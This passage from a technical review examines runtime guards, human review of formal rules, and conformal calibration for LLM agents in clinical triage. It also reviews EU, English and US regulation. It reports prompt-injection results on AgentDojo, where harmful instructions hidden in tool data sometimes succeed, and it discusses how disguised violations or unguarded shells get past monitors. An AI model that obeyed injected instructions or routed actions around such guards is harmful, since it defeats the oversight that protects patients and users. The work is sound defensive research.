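Prasad and colleagues also tested access-control policies, which are closer to enterprise rules. One set out who may read or edit financial documents. Of the people who chose a policy from a list, 40% to 46% chose correctly, compared with 60% to 70% of those who judged examples. The gain was statistically significant for two of the three policies.

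In another test, none of the candidate patterns for recognising valid dates was correct. Only 26% of people who read the list of patterns noticed, compared with 66% to 70% of those who judged examples. Part of this gain may come from a tendency to reject everything, since people who judged examples were also more likely to reject every access-control policy, even though one was correct. For a clinic, rejecting a correct rule is safer than accepting a wrong one, because it leads to another look at the rule.

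Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, build the formula from the user's judgements. Their software lists all formulas up to a certain size, shows the user a trace that two of them classify differently, and removes every formula that conflicts with the user's answer. Across 36 target rules, it started with ten labelled traces and found the right formula after fewer than seven questions on average. The number of candidates sometimes exceeded five million.

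A program that always labelled the traces correctly took the user's place. A tired clinician would make mistakes, and one wrong label would remove the correct formula from the list. In early trials with people, Prasad and colleagues let a single judgement eliminate a candidate formula. Many participants eliminated every candidate, including the correct one, so the team raised the threshold to two judgements.

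Both methods also depend on what the traces show. If a trace lists only *read_allergies*, *read_medicines* and *recommend*, a clinician will accept it without knowing that the drug was for Ben. The examples must include the patient, the drug and the result of each lookup, and the candidate rules must be able to refer to these details.

### Repeated translation and translation back into English

Software can also compare several translations of the same sentence. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) tested this with the VERIMED system on 64 safety requirements for haemodialysis machines, which clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each requirement five times. Z3, the solver that MENTOR also uses, then searched for a machine state that one translation allowed and another did not.

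It found such disagreements for 12 of the 64 requirements (19%). In one case, the document set one air-detection threshold for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another for "200 to 400 mL/min", so the translations differed at exactly 200 mL/min. The model then used the disputed cases to rewrite each ambiguous requirement, after which all five translations agreed for every requirement.

Agreement after the rewrite shows that the new wording is clear, but the model may have picked the wrong threshold for 200 mL/min, so a clinical engineer has to choose it. The method is most useful for finding questions for an engineer to answer, because an engineer can answer "which limit applies at 200 mL/min?" without reading a formula.

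Hall and Eiers also had the model translate the rules back into English and then into formulas again. All 64 kept their meaning. For a second device, a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief, 135 of 144 rules kept their meaning at first, and the rest did after one round of repair.

This check can find details lost in translation, but it compares the formula with itself, not with what the hospital wanted. Translated back, half of R1 reads "The agent does not recommend a drug until it has read the allergies". A nurse would probably approve that sentence because it sounds just like the original rule. A more useful version would spell out what the formula allows: "Once the agent has read any patient's allergies and medicines, it may recommend drugs to every patient." The results for the text format in the capture-the-flag experiment also suggest that plain English alone helps little.

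### What VERIMED found with planted faults

To test whether VERIMED would detect dangerous changes, Hall and Eiers introduced a plausible fault, such as a changed limit, into each of the 64 requirements. It detected 63 of the faults by comparing each faulty rule with the original formal version, so it needs a trusted version to start from. Checking only whether the rules contradicted each other would have found none of the faults, including one that reversed the required response to fluid that was too cold.

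VERIMED missed one fault because its fixed list of 85 variables could not express the difference. R1 has a similar problem. If the list has no variable for the patient's identity, all five translations will leave it out and the software will report agreement.

Another check was for requirements that the others made unnecessary. It flagged a low-pressure alarm on the line that returns blood to the patient, because another requirement stated that this pressure always stays at least 22.5 mmHg above the limit. Taken literally, that means the alarm is never needed. But if the statement is a design goal that the machine might fail to meet, deleting the alarm would remove the protection against that failure. Hall and Eiers therefore treat such a flag as a reason for an engineer to review the requirement, not as proof that it is unnecessary.

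VERIMED describes the machine's current state and only approximates rules about the order of events, such as "the pump stops and remains stopped". It could not represent R1 or R2 properly without further work. Hall and Eiers also warn against using VERIMED's results in safety-critical work without independent expert review.

### What physicians thought of generated procedures

No clinician judged the rules in the tests of PICK and VERIMED, but Guindani, Camilli and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to judge theirs in *Agentic Generation of Structured Clinical Specifications for Digital Healthcare Services*. Their system, MARACTUS, uses a language model to turn medical guidelines and papers into decision trees, in which each box is an action and each arrow is a condition. One set of trees covered ventilator settings for severe lung failure, and the other drug doses during anaesthesia.

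GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 80 trees, and software found 78 of them (97.5%) correctly formed within three attempts. Two physicians in anaesthesia and intensive care then rated 40 trees each on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings were much less favourable.

| What the physicians rated | Trees scoring 4 or 5 | Average, ventilator | Average, anaesthesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the quantities | 50% | 3.90 | 2.54 |
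| Soundness of the actions | 60% | 3.64 | 2.74 |
| Soundness of the conditions | 46% | 3.69 | 2.36 |

The conditions, which determine when to act, scored well in fewer than half of the trees. A clinic that relied on the format check would have accepted almost all of the trees.

The team also ran the 40 ventilator trees on a simulated patient. In 25 runs (62.5%), the tree brought at least as many of five vital signs into a safe range as a physician had on the same simulator. The comparison covers only one physician and one kind of simulated patient. No tree had more than one rater, so the ratings can't show whether physicians would agree with each other. Guindani and colleagues call for formal clinical validation before any use in care.

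The physicians could judge the trees because a tree shows medical quantities and actions instead of logical symbols. That makes trees a good format for review, but the study did not test whether the physicians would find a particular error.

### How Amazon asks customers to review extracted rules

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, already sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a language model's answers with a company's policy, such as its rules on leave. The customer uploads the policy, and the service turns it into logical rules and variables.

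AWS then asks the customer to review the rules alongside a "fidelity report". The report scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it, and links each rule to the statements it came from. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyRuleReport* also includes a written justification for each rule's accuracy score. After the review, the customer writes test questions and answers. The service can generate further scenarios, and customers can save their tests and rerun them when the policy changes.

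The links are useful because they let someone in human resources compare a rule with a sentence they know. The scores need more care because they measure how well the rules match the document, so rules from an outdated leave policy could score highly. A high score might also encourage reviewers to skim if they already lean towards approval.

In June 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* announced automated ways to improve a policy with less manual effort. If software changes the rules after an expert has approved them, that approval doesn't cover the changed rules. Customers can guard against this by deploying a numbered version of the policy, which nobody can edit (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*), and reviewing each new version before switching to it.

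### Over-reliance and the value of a signature

A clinician's signature on a set of rules adds assurance only if the clinician would have refused to sign a bad set. Prasad and colleagues expect people who must approve complex formal text to confirm it without much thought, as they do with security warnings and medical alerts. They attribute this partly to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

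The evidence on how clinicians judge model output is mixed and indirect. The two doctors who reviewed Sentinel's disputed ratings could read its reasoning first, and there was no comparison group who hadn't seen it, so it is unclear whether they deferred to the agent or agreed with it independently. The physicians who reviewed the MARACTUS trees were willing to give low marks. Neither study included deliberate errors, so neither shows how many wrong rules a clinician would approve.

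Omissions are especially hard to catch. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a patient once treated with the chemotherapy drug bleomycin, for whom high oxygen levels during an anaesthetic can cause fatal lung damage even years later. If a model leaves bleomycin out of its summary, nothing in the summary prompts the anaesthetist to ask about it. Clegg and colleagues write that the only way to check for omissions is to compare the output with the source by hand. A reviewer of rules should therefore start from the written procedure and look for the rule that matches each clause.

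Clegg and colleagues also propose calling in a person when several automated evaluators disagree. This would save clinicians time, but they would never see a mistake that all the evaluators share. A hospital using this method would also need people to check a random sample of the cases where the evaluators agreed.

Clinicians reviewing a formula could guard against being swayed by its verdicts by labelling the traces before seeing them, as the clinicians in the Sentinel study rated readings without seeing the agent's ratings. Hurley and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which making people engage with a decision led them to rely on AI more appropriately, although they disliked being made to.

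A hospital can also test its reviewers by planting wrong rules among the real ones, as Hall and Eiers did to test their software. If a reviewer catches all of 10 planted rules, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the reviewer's miss rate is below about 26%, by the same calculation as for missed emergencies. Catching all of 30 would lower the limit to about 10%. These figures apply only if the planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones.

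### What a review record should contain

A useful record would show an outsider what the reviewers looked at and what they could have missed. The evidence for the different parts of such a record varies a great deal.

| Item in the record | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| Example traces, with the clinician's verdict on each and the formula's | **Tested with people.** Judging examples improved accuracy on several tasks for Prasad and colleagues, but the participants were not clinicians. |
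| Disagreements between repeated translations, and who settled each one | **Tested on software only.** Hall and Eiers found 12 ambiguous requirements in 64, but no expert confirmed the final wording. |
| Each rule in plain English, including what it permits | **Weak.** English text did not significantly improve accuracy for Siu and colleagues, and nobody there tested wording that spells out what a rule permits. |
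| Every clause of the procedure, with its matching rule or the reason it has none | **Practice only.** Soteria's developers and AWS use versions of this check. |
| Planted wrong rules, and how many the reviewer caught | **Untested as a safeguard.** The approval bias that Siu and colleagues found is a reason to try it. |
| Names of the person who knows the procedure and the person who can read the formulas | **Indirect.** People trained in logic still made many errors in the studies by Siu and Greenman and their colleagues. |
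| Versions of the procedure, the rules and the translating model, with a trigger for the next review | **Practice only.** Without them, nobody can tell which rules the signature covers. |

Many sign-off forms also ask how confident the reviewer is. The decision to deploy should not depend on that answer, because the people who knew formal methods best in the capture-the-flag experiment were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

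## What a runtime guard can and cannot guarantee

Even when reviewers have confirmed every rule, software that checks each tool call can enforce only some of them. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which ones, and what guarantee remains when a rule depends on a language model's judgement. Ray's running example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments for a user under three rules:

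- **Privacy:** never email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- **Spending cap:** never transfer more than a fixed total to any one recipient in a day.
- **Revocation:** once the user withdraws access, send nothing more.

A guard needs a running total for each recipient and a trusted clock to enforce the spending cap. To enforce revocation, it only needs to record whether a revocation has occurred. The privacy rule is harder because enforcing it depends on a judgement about whether an email contains personal information, and that judgement can be wrong.

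### The rules a guard can enforce exactly

Ray first assumes that the guard always gets true answers to such questions. The guard decides on each call before the call runs, and calls cannot be undone. It must stop every breach without blocking or changing any call in a run that follows the rules. Ray proves that such a guard can enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the guard's memory can track what the rule depends on.

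The "if" half describes how to build the guard. Like AgentLTL's check during a run, the guard blocks any call that would create a bad prefix, which no later call can repair. If the cap is $500 and $450 has been paid, it blocks a $60 transfer and allows a $50 one. Every run that breaks a safety property contains a bad prefix, so the guard stops every such run. A run that follows the rule never contains one, so the guard blocks none of its calls.

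For the "only if" half, suppose a guard could enforce a rule that is not a safety property. Then some run breaks the rule even though the agent could still have gone on to comply after every step. At each step, the history so far is the same as in a run that complies. The guard must not disturb that compliant run, so it allows the call. It therefore allows every call in the run that breaks the rule. Ray shows that this argument also applies to a guard that sometimes blocks at random.

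The memory condition has a similar proof. Anyone could test a sequence of calls for a breach by feeding it to a working guard and seeing whether the guard blocks a call, so the guard must have enough memory to recognise a breach. For R1, the guard must remember which patients' allergies and medicines the agent has read.

Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that software that watches a program and stops it can enforce only safety properties. Ray extends this result to irreversible calls that carry unlimited data, such as names and amounts, and adds the exact condition on memory.

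### Why no guard can ensure a later confirmation

"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because a missing confirmation could still arrive later. The guard must decide whether to allow the payment before it can observe whether a confirmation follows. If it allows the payment and the agent never confirms, the money has gone and the rule is broken. Blocking the payment may interfere with an agent that would have confirmed on the next call.

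Software that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would solve the problem. Theorists call such software an edit automaton. It works only if the payment can wait and the confirmation can arrive before the payment goes through, which a bank receipt cannot.

### What this means for escalation

R2, the rule that the agent escalates after a red flag, has the same form as the payment rule. "Do not close before escalating" is a safety property, so a guard can enforce it by refusing to let the agent close the case first, as MENTOR does with its `done` call. But the guard cannot make the agent escalate, and the agent might instead keep asking questions, crash, or wait for a reply from a patient who has collapsed.

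Adding a deadline to a requirement does not let a guard enforce it by blocking calls. "Escalate within ten minutes" is a safety property, since a breach happens at a definite moment, but blocking calls cannot prevent that breach. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a guard can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. In the paper's example, a delivery must follow each request within three time units. If the fourth tick comes without a delivery, the policy is violated, and the guard cannot block the tick.

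Schneider noted that a guard can enforce such a rule if the limit is counted in steps instead of seconds, because the guard can halt the program before it exceeds the limit. This would be of little use in triage, because halting an agent after three calls without an escalation prevents a fourth call but does not alert a clinician to the patient.

Other systems have the same limit. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes security rules enforced inside an operating system. A rule can specify "deny" only when the breach would come from an action that can be blocked. For a missed deadline, it can only raise an alert. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested a guard that refuses wrong bookings, and the remaining failures were omissions.

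A guard that can take actions itself is more powerful. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) has a separate category for actions that the enforcing software can cause, such as erasing a person's data. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes software that inserts a required action just before the deadline. A clinic could have software page a clinician if nine minutes pass after a red flag without an escalation. That would enforce the ten-minute limit as long as the software recognised the red flag and the pager worked, though someone would still have to answer the page.

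### Rule sets that nobody can fully analyse

Before using a set of rules, an author might want to check that it can block something, since a rule that never fires is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can do this check for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero. Two such counters can imitate any computer program, so an author could write a rule that fires only if the imitated program stops. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. A guard could still enforce such a rule call by call, because only the analysis in advance is impossible.

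Many practical rules are simpler. The check becomes possible when counters only go up, each comparison is with a fixed number, and each recipient or patient has a separate count. The software can then ignore how far a total has passed its cap, which leaves a limited number of cases. It also needs to examine only one recipient, because a rule that can block a payment to anyone can also block one when there is only a single recipient.

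Spending caps, quotas, login before access and revocation fit within these limits. So would "no more than four doses of paracetamol per patient per day", given a trusted clock, though the analysis cannot show that four is the right number. The analysis needs only moderate memory (it is in PSPACE), but it may take a very long time on a large rule set.

### Fewer misses cost more false blocks

R4 forbids falsely reassuring messages. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), checks on a trace's structure cannot decide whether free text breaks a rule about its meaning. A guard for R4 therefore needs a judge to give each message a risk score. The guard blocks messages that score at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more falsely reassuring messages but also blocks more acceptable ones.

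For a given miss rate, no combination of rules using the same information can reduce the rate of false blocks below a certain minimum. Ray takes this limit from a 1933 statistical result by Neyman and Pearson.

Suppose an agent drafts 10,000 messages and 100 of them are falsely reassuring. The table uses the idealised judge from Ray's simulation, whose scores for good and bad messages follow two bell curves 2.5 standard deviations apart.

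| Target miss rate | Bad messages sent | Good messages blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | about 1,100 (11%) | 1 in 13 |
| 5% | 5 | about 1,940 (20%) | 1 in 21 |
| 1% | 1 | about 4,270 (43%) | 1 in 44 |

Most blocks are wrong because good messages far outnumber falsely reassuring ones. If 1,000 of the 10,000 messages were falsely reassuring, the same judge at a 5% miss rate would be right in about one block in three.

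This judge has an AUROC of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, but it cannot meet a target of at most 5% missed and 10% falsely blocked, which Ray gives as an example of a usable requirement. A clinic should therefore ask a supplier for both error rates at the threshold it will use.

Extra context can improve the trade-off if the judge uses it. Ray made 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls and text, differing only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised case the higher risk score in almost every pair (0.967, counting ties as half). The rate was 0.561 for a judge with 3 billion parameters and 0.500, no better than guessing, for one with 0.5 billion.

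Exact rules can also be too broad. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) reports that the generic rules in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* were triggered by 29.3% of harmless runs. A guard that never interferes with compliant runs may therefore still interfere with harmless runs that break a badly chosen rule.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal calibration is a way to choose the threshold so that the average miss rate stays below a target. For R4, it would work like this:

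1. Clinicians label n messages that break the rule.
2. The judge scores each of them.
3. Software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and calculates k = ⌊(n + 1)δ⌋, where δ is the target miss rate and the brackets mean "round down".
4. The k-th lowest score becomes the threshold. If k is 0, the guard blocks every message.

For a target of 1%, the clinic needs at least 99 labelled violations, because k is at least 1 only when (n + 1) × 0.01 ≥ 1. With 98, k = ⌊0.99⌋ = 0, and the guard blocks everything.

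If a new violation resembles the 99 labelled ones, each of the 100 is equally likely to have the lowest score. The guard misses the new violation only if that violation scores below the other 99, so the chance of a miss is at most 1 in 100.

Ray doesn't state the figure of 99, but it follows from the formula, and the experimental results are consistent with that formula. Ray had 35 violations and used half of them at a time to set the threshold, which gave at most 18. A 5% target needs 19, and at that target the guard blocked everything with each of the 23 judges.

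A guard can meet the minimum and still not be useful, because with 99 violations the threshold is the lowest score among them. If the judge gave just one violation a score of 5 out of 100, the guard would block every message that scored 5 or more.

The guarantee also requires future violations to resemble the labelled ones. They did in Ray's simulation, where unsafe runs occurred 0.98%, 4.86% and 9.51% of the time for targets of 1%, 5% and 10%. A clinic could easily break this condition by inventing its examples, taking them from an older model, or starting to treat a new group of patients. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a scan reader calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults and then used where only 5% of patients are infants. Giving some examples more weight can correct for a known change in the mix,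 but only if the relationship between the scans and the diseases stays the same.

The guarantee does not hold against people who disguise a violation, unless someone has established how much their disguises can raise the miss rate.

### What an average bound leaves out

The 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 violations the clinic might have collected, but the clinic has only one set. If no scores tie, there is a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that its threshold misses more than 1% of violations. To be 95% confident of missing fewer than 1% of violations, the clinic would need 299 labelled violations, by the same calculation as for missed emergencies, and would have to keep their lowest score as the threshold.

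The miss rate also varies less with more example violations. At a 1% target, the formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a standard deviation of about one percentage point with 99 violations and 0.3 points with 999.

A guard with a low average miss rate can still fail completely for one group of patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but might never be right for those under 25. If 1% of an agent's falsely reassuring messages go to patients who write in a second language, a guard with a 1% miss rate could miss all of those messages.

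A clinic can calibrate separately for groups it chooses in advance, but each group then needs its own 99 violations. To keep misses below 1% in every group that accounts for at least a tenth of violations, including groups it did not choose in advance, the clinic could aim for 0.1% overall, which takes at least 999 violations. For predicted ranges, such as the likely range of a fall in blood pressure, Barber and colleagues proved that no method does substantially better than tightening the overall target in this way without further assumptions.

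Longer runs also require more labelled violations. If an agent sends ten messages and the guard may miss 1% of violations at each step, the chance of at least one miss could approach 10%. Ray therefore divides the target by the number of steps. A 1% bound for a ten-step run becomes 0.1% per step, which again requires at least 999 labelled violations.

This is very cautious because it allows for a violation at every step. If one message in 100 is a violation, a guard that misses 1% of violations has roughly a 0.1% chance of letting one through in a ten-message run. The clinic could instead calibrate on whole labelled runs, which needs only 99 runs for a 1% bound, but future runs would then have to resemble them from start to finish.

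### Why logs from an unguarded agent can mislead

When a guard blocks a call, the agent sees the refusal and does something else. The effect on task success can go either way. Sah and colleagues' agents rarely recovered after a blocked call, but Reddy and colleagues' guard raised task success. Ray proves that logs from unguarded runs and judge scores are not enough to determine the effect.

The proof compares two agents, A and B, which could be triage agents. Half of each agent's first messages are falsely reassuring, and the judge gives every message the same score. If the first message is sent, the second is always acceptable, so logs recorded without a guard look identical for the two agents. If a guard blocks the first message, agent A's second attempt is always acceptable, but half of agent B's second attempts are falsely reassuring.

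To let nothing bad through, the guard must block each agent's first message, because the scores don't help it tell good first messages from bad ones. It can then let agent A continue, but it must also block agent B's second message. On average, it blocks 0.5 good messages per run for A and 1.0 for B. The unguarded logs contain no blocks, so they could not have shown this difference.

If developers know how an agent reacts to a refusal, they can design a better guard. In a small model by Ray, the agent retries once after a block. The second attempt always gets the same score, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the first attempt looked risky and 2% of the time if it did not. With at most 5% of runs unsafe, the best guard that remembered the first score blocked 0.551 acceptable proposals per run, compared with 0.863 for a guard that used only the current score and step number, and 1.137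 for one fixed threshold. These are calculations for an invented agent, and measuring a real agent's reactions would take many guarded runs.

Calibration has the same weakness, because after the guard blocks an action, the agent may propose violations unlike those in its old logs. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) studies how to choose a threshold when using it changes the data. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) shows that once the model and the behaviour it causes have nearly settled, calibrating on fresh data restores the guarantee, apart from a small penalty. Neither result is specific to agents, but they suggest collecting labelled violations with the guard on and recalibrating until the threshold stops changing.

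### Ray's experiments

Ray first tested the 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some of the data an agent reads contains harmful instructions. The judges' AUROC ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. With Gemma-2-9B and a target miss rate of 10%, the guard missed 1.0% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable instructions. With a target of 20%, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the uncertainty range extended to 26.4%, so Ray does not count the target as met.

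The instructions lacked their surrounding conversation, which may have made the task unusually hard. On 60 hand-made tool calls with a 10% target, the false-block rate was 58% with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 3% with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

Ray then ran a small agent, Qwen2.5 7B, on the full AgentDojo tasks, with 949 runs for each guard.

| Guard | Calls blocked | Runs in which the harmful instruction succeeded | Tasks completed |
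|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Lenient (7B judge) | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| Strict (3B judge) | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The strict guard clearly reduced harm, while the lenient guard's effect was not statistically significant across the task groups. Much of the disruption caused by the strict guard brought no benefit. In office work, the largest group, no harmful instruction succeeded even without a guard, yet the strict guard blocked 85% of calls there and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

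Good scores on the short instructions did not guarantee good results in live runs. Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 0.813 on the instructions but did not significantly reduce harm at any of three thresholds. In the banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls, and harmful outcomes fell from 12 to 9 out of 144.

To see whether blocking affects later behaviour, Ray repeated 389 of the tasks with and without each guard. With the strict guard, 34 tasks had a harmful outcome only without the guard, and 5 only with it. For the lenient guard, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray takes the harmful outcomes that occurred only with a guard as proof that blocking creates new failures.

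That is plausible, but some of those cases may be due to chance. When Ray repeated these tasks with the same settings, the number of harmful outcomes fell from 45 to 38 without a guard and rose from 4 to 9 with the strict one. Repeating each task several times under each condition would separate the guard's effect from ordinary variation. The live guards also used fixed thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, so their results do not test the calibration guarantee.

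### Assumptions a critic could reject

The assumption that the guard gets true answers is the easiest to reject, because an allergy record may be wrong and software may fail to recognise a red flag. In either case, the guarantee for R1 fails in the same way as Soteria's does when a tool returns a false result. The negative half of the theorem still holds, because a guard that cannot enforce R2 with perfect information cannot do so with worse information.

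The assumption that every action passes through the guard may also fail. Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has found every way to send one, including those hidden deep in the system. An agent with a general-purpose shell, such as Sentinel, can send messages in many ways. A clinic can make the assumption more realistic by removing the shell and giving the agent a short list of narrow tools.

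The theorem also assumes that blocking a call has no effect, although a blocked call can delay care or leave a booking partly changed. It still correctly identifies which rules a guard can enforce, but it cannot show that enforcing them helps the patient.

A clinic might reasonably let the guard interfere with some runs that comply with R2, and replace R2 with a stricter rule that the first call after a red flag must be an escalation. This is a safety property, so a guard can enforce it by blocking every other call until the agent escalates. The guard would also stop an agent from first looking up which clinician is on call, so the clinic would need to supply that information in advance. The trade-off seems worthwhile for crushing chest pain, though the agent could still fail to escalate.

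The calibration guarantee depends on the least secure assumption, that future violations will resemble the labelled ones. They may not, because the guard can change what the agent proposes. Without that assumption, the 1% is only a target, and the clinic would have to measure the miss rate on guarded runs. Ray's argument about unguarded logs does not need the assumption, because two agents with the same logs but different reactions to a block are enough to prove the point.

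## What laws and certificates require of triage and enterprise agents

Ray's guarantees depend on conditions that someone has to check, such as every tool call passing through the guard. Laws, safety standards and certificates divide this kind of work among manufacturers, hospitals and outside assessors. Several of the main ones require records or tests that could include checking an agent's live traces against its procedure, but none expressly requires that check.

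Some of the most relevant law has not yet taken effect.

| Rules | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| EU Medical Devices Regulation | In force, with a reform under negotiation |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 (England) | In force in their 2018 versions, under review |
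| US device law and FDA guidance on decision support | In force; FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 | Voluntary |

The AI Act dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

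### When the EU AI Act treats triage as high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A triage agent can be high-risk either because emergency triage is on the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III, point 5(d)) or because the agent is a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples for the listed use:

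- **High-risk:** software that ranks patients in an emergency department, a chatbot that judges the urgency of a mental health crisis, and software that flags life-threatening calls in a queue for a human call-taker.
- **Outside the listed use:** software that books appointments, transcribes emergency calls or estimates healing times for bed planning.
- **Listed but exempt:** a tool that shows rescuers where casualties are and what their temperatures are, without ranking them.

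A triage system is still high-risk if a clinician approves each decision, because human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems. Splitting the work between agents doesn't change the classification either, because the European Commission treats an agent that collects symptoms and another that ranks the patients as a single system.

The draft is not binding. Its triage examples involve emergency departments, emergency calls and crisis services, so it is unclear whether its triage category includes an agent that sorts routine readings from patients at home, as Sentinel does.

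Annex III of the EU AI Act doesn't list refunds, bookings or ordinary questions about documents, so most enterprise agents are not high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants or decides who receives essential public benefits is usually high-risk. A lighter duty, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to design agents so that people talking to them know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

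### When a company can assess its own triage agent

If the agent is not a medical device, the provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) can do the assessment itself, without an outside body. The provider checks the system against the Act, signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database.

A notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess products, must usually assess a medical device. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that only non-sterile devices in Class I, the lowest risk class, with no measuring function can avoid this. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in a higher class. Under the AI Act's amended Article 43(3), the assessment required by device law also covers the Act's requirements. Team-NB, an association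 of notified bodies, describes this as one integrated procedure.

The agent in the example triage procedure recommends drugs to individual patients, so it would almost certainly count as a device. Software that only orders the queue in an emergency department might not, and its maker could then do the assessment alone. Yet putting a patient with a heart attack at the bottom of the queue can be as dangerous as giving a patient the wrong drug.

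Some agents are on the Annex III list and are also devices that need a notified body. Osborne Clarke reads the draft guidelines as applying both routes at once, but the draft appears to use the Annex III route only when the device route does not apply. The 2026 amendments specify that these agents follow the device-law procedure but give no separate start date for them, so a cautious manufacturer would prepare for December 2027.

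The rules for medical devices may change again. Under a Commission proposal, most of the AI Act's requirements would no longer apply to devices directly and would instead come through device law. CPME (2026), an association of European doctors, reproduces the proposal's text in its suggested amendments. The Council of the EU reported in mid-2026 that Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027. Parliament's health committee has now adopted its own position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*.

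### Risk management, logging and human oversight

Three of the AI Act's duties relate directly to R1, the rule that the agent must read a patient's allergies and medicines before it recommends a drug.

**Risk management (Article 9).** The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. This work must continue for as long as the system is in use. Staff have often given patients drugs despite a recorded allergy to them, so a provider could hardly argue that an agent's failure to check for allergies was unforeseeable.

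Article 12 requires the system to automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. Providers and deployers (the organisations that use the system) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 12 does not specifically require a triage system to log each tool call with its arguments and result. A provider might try to defend logging only the agent's final advice, but such a log could not reveal a skipped allergy check and would arguably defeat the article's purpose.

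Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, says that the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article specifically mentions automation bias. A nurse who sees only "recommend amoxicillin" cannot tell whether the agent read the allergy record. A screen showing which records the agent opened, and when, would make oversight much more useful.

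### England's hazard logs and safety cases

England's two clinical safety standards cover health software whether or not it uses AI. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other care organisations that use their products. Both require a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk, to approve the safety documents.

The central document is the hazard log, which lists what could harm a patient and what people have done about it. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to show the life of each hazard from its detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with dated or numbered updates. An entry for the triage agent might look like this:

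| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent recommends a drug to which the patient is allergic. |
| Possible causes | The agent skips the allergy lookup, the lookup fails, the agent ignores the result, or the record is wrong. |
| Manufacturer's control | A guard blocks the recommendation until the agent has read that patient's record. |
| Hospital's control | Staff keep allergy records up to date, and a pharmacist checks each prescription. |
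| Evidence | Tests of the guard and a review of sample traces |
| Remaining risk | Severity and likelihood after these controls, with the name of the person responsible |

In a clinical safety case report, the manufacturer uses the log and other evidence to argue that the product is safe enough for its stated use. The manufacturer gives this report to the hospital, which then writes its own about local conditions, such as how the agent connects to the hospital's records and who answers an escalation at night. Each needs the other's work because the manufacturer cannot know whether a particular hospital's allergy records are complete, and the hospital has few ways to find faults inside the agent.

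NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives the current versions as 4.2 and 3.2, both from 2018. It explains that health bodies must "have regard to" these standards, which is a weaker duty than compliance, although NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is legally required. Parliament has since created powers to make such standards binding on health bodies and IT suppliers, and NHS England expects to use these powers in future versions.

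A public consultation on the standards ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The 11 focus groups held earlier all wanted the standards to stay mandatory. They named AI governance among the gaps and consistently found current enforcement insufficient. The standards do not require an outside body to certify the product, and the safety officer who approves an organisation's documents is usually its employee or contractor.

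### When decision-support software is a medical device in the United States

In 2016, the US Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
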